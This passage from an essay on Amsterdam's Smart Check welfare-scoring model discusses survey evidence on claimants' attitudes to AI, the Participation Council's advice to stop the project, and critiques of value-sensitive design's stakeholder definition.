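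An opinion poll would easily hide the difference. If claimants make up 21% of the public and score 5.9 points lower than non-claimants, the overall average will be only 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average. A government that followed the overall average would mainly be following non-claimants, most of whom will never have their own applications scored.

Asking other people to speak for claimants doesn't work well either. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points in the first American survey. British non-claimants overestimated it by 4.2 points, even though the researchers paid them three pence for each guess within five points of the truth. Knowing a claimant or having claimed other benefits in the past made no detectable difference. British claimants guessed non-claimants' answers almost exactly. The ten experts who weighed values for smart meters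 also had to imagine the public's views, so their weights may contain similar errors.

In the December 2024 survey, the claimants' advantage was less clear. They correctly judged how much non-claimants cared about speed but underestimated how much non-claimants cared about accuracy. Respondents had to choose one of two AI programs, so the survey couldn't show whether anyone wanted neither.

The British survey also told some participants that they could appeal to a public servant. They believed this, but it had no statistically significant effect on which option they preferred. The finding is relevant to Amsterdam because the city relied on human checks after each flag to make the model acceptable. However, the survey concerned a wrongful rejection, while Smart Check could only cause an investigation.

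*Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), the Max Planck Society's press release on the study, uses Smart Check as its main example and reports the researchers' call for vulnerable groups to help develop such systems. Amsterdam did involve such a group, and the group advised the city to stop.

### Shaping a system or refusing it

The Participation Council's advice counts as a refusal if the city was asking whether to build Smart Check. If the city was asking how to build it, the council had given some useful suggestions about variables and some opinions that the team could set aside.

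The technique of value dams, which removes options that even a few stakeholders strongly oppose, has the same ambiguity. If "score applications with a model" had been on Amsterdam's list of options, the council's opposition would have removed it. If the list had contained only features the model might use, the council could have removed features such as an applicant's age, but not the model itself. Value-sensitive design allows designers to list the whole project as an option but doesn't require it.

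A designer could also object that people shouldn't have a veto over checks on themselves, since taxpayers would probably vote against tax audits. The city's money comes from other residents, who have an interest in accurate payments, and the city argued that checks also protect recipients from building up debts. These are good reasons not to treat the council's advice as binding, but weaker reasons to ignore its argument about proportion, which didn't depend on who made it. De Zwart, who had no benefits at stake, reached a similar conclusion in November 2023, when he advised the city that it hadn't shown the model to be useful or necessary enough to justify the risk of unequal treatment.

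Value-sensitive design's definition of a stakeholder can't determine how much weight the council's views deserved. In *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) criticize that definition using an imaginary tool much like COMPAS. They take the method to imply that designers should value the perspective of everyone who counts as a stakeholder.

They object that this definition includes the wrong people. The owner of a private prison earns more if the tool overestimates risk and courts jail more people. The owner is clearly affected, so designers who follow the definition have no reason to exclude them.

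The definition may also leave out people who should have a say. Ajmani and colleagues imagine an alien whom the people of Earth have elected to make their laws. It lives light-years away and doesn't care what happens here, so no system can affect it and it isn't a stakeholder. Yet designers surely ought to listen to an elected lawmaker. The example is deliberately far-fetched to exclude every way a real legislator might be affected, such as losing the next election.

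The method deals with the prison owner by concentrating on key stakeholders, the people the technology affects significantly. But the designer decides who they are, and an owner whose income depends on the tool might well qualify. Ajmani and colleagues therefore propose counting only legitimate stakeholders, to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation. They also suggest that designers adopt an explicit ethical theory to rank people's claims. Their example is critical race theory, which would give priority to marginalized groups.

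The criticism of the original definition is fair, although designers can value someone's perspective without giving them what they want. A designer might interview the prison owner to find out who would gain from the tool's mistakes. The proposed replacement also has problems. It excludes the prison owner partly because the owner isn't paying for the tool, so an owner who bought it would presumably become legitimate. In Amsterdam, Deloitte would qualify through its contract. The alien's claim rests on its election, which gives it authority over the system but doesn't give the system an obligation to the alien.

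That distinction is useful for Smart Check. The city had obligations to welfare applicants, who have a legal right to benefits if they qualify, and the elected city council had authority over the project. The Participation Council could argue for the applicants' claims, but only the city council and its officials could legitimately end the project. It ended in roughly this way, though the politicians acted after the pilot, when they had evidence of bias, rather than when the people affected first objected.

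A stronger right of refusal could leave that authority in place. The city could have asked the Participation Council whether it wanted any such model before paying for one, and required the elected council to answer any objections in public before the work continued. The choice would also have had to take the caseworkers into account, since refusing a model means keeping the existing process. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said that she and her colleagues had always considered that process discriminatory.

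She and other advocates wanted the city to work on different problems, such as the rising cost of living and the constant demand for documents. De Zwart asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. The city would have had to choose its fairness measure again for that model, because a false positive might mean an unnecessary letter, while a false negative would leave someone without money they were due. It would also have had to search the records of people who had never asked it for anything, and the Participation Council might have objected to that too.
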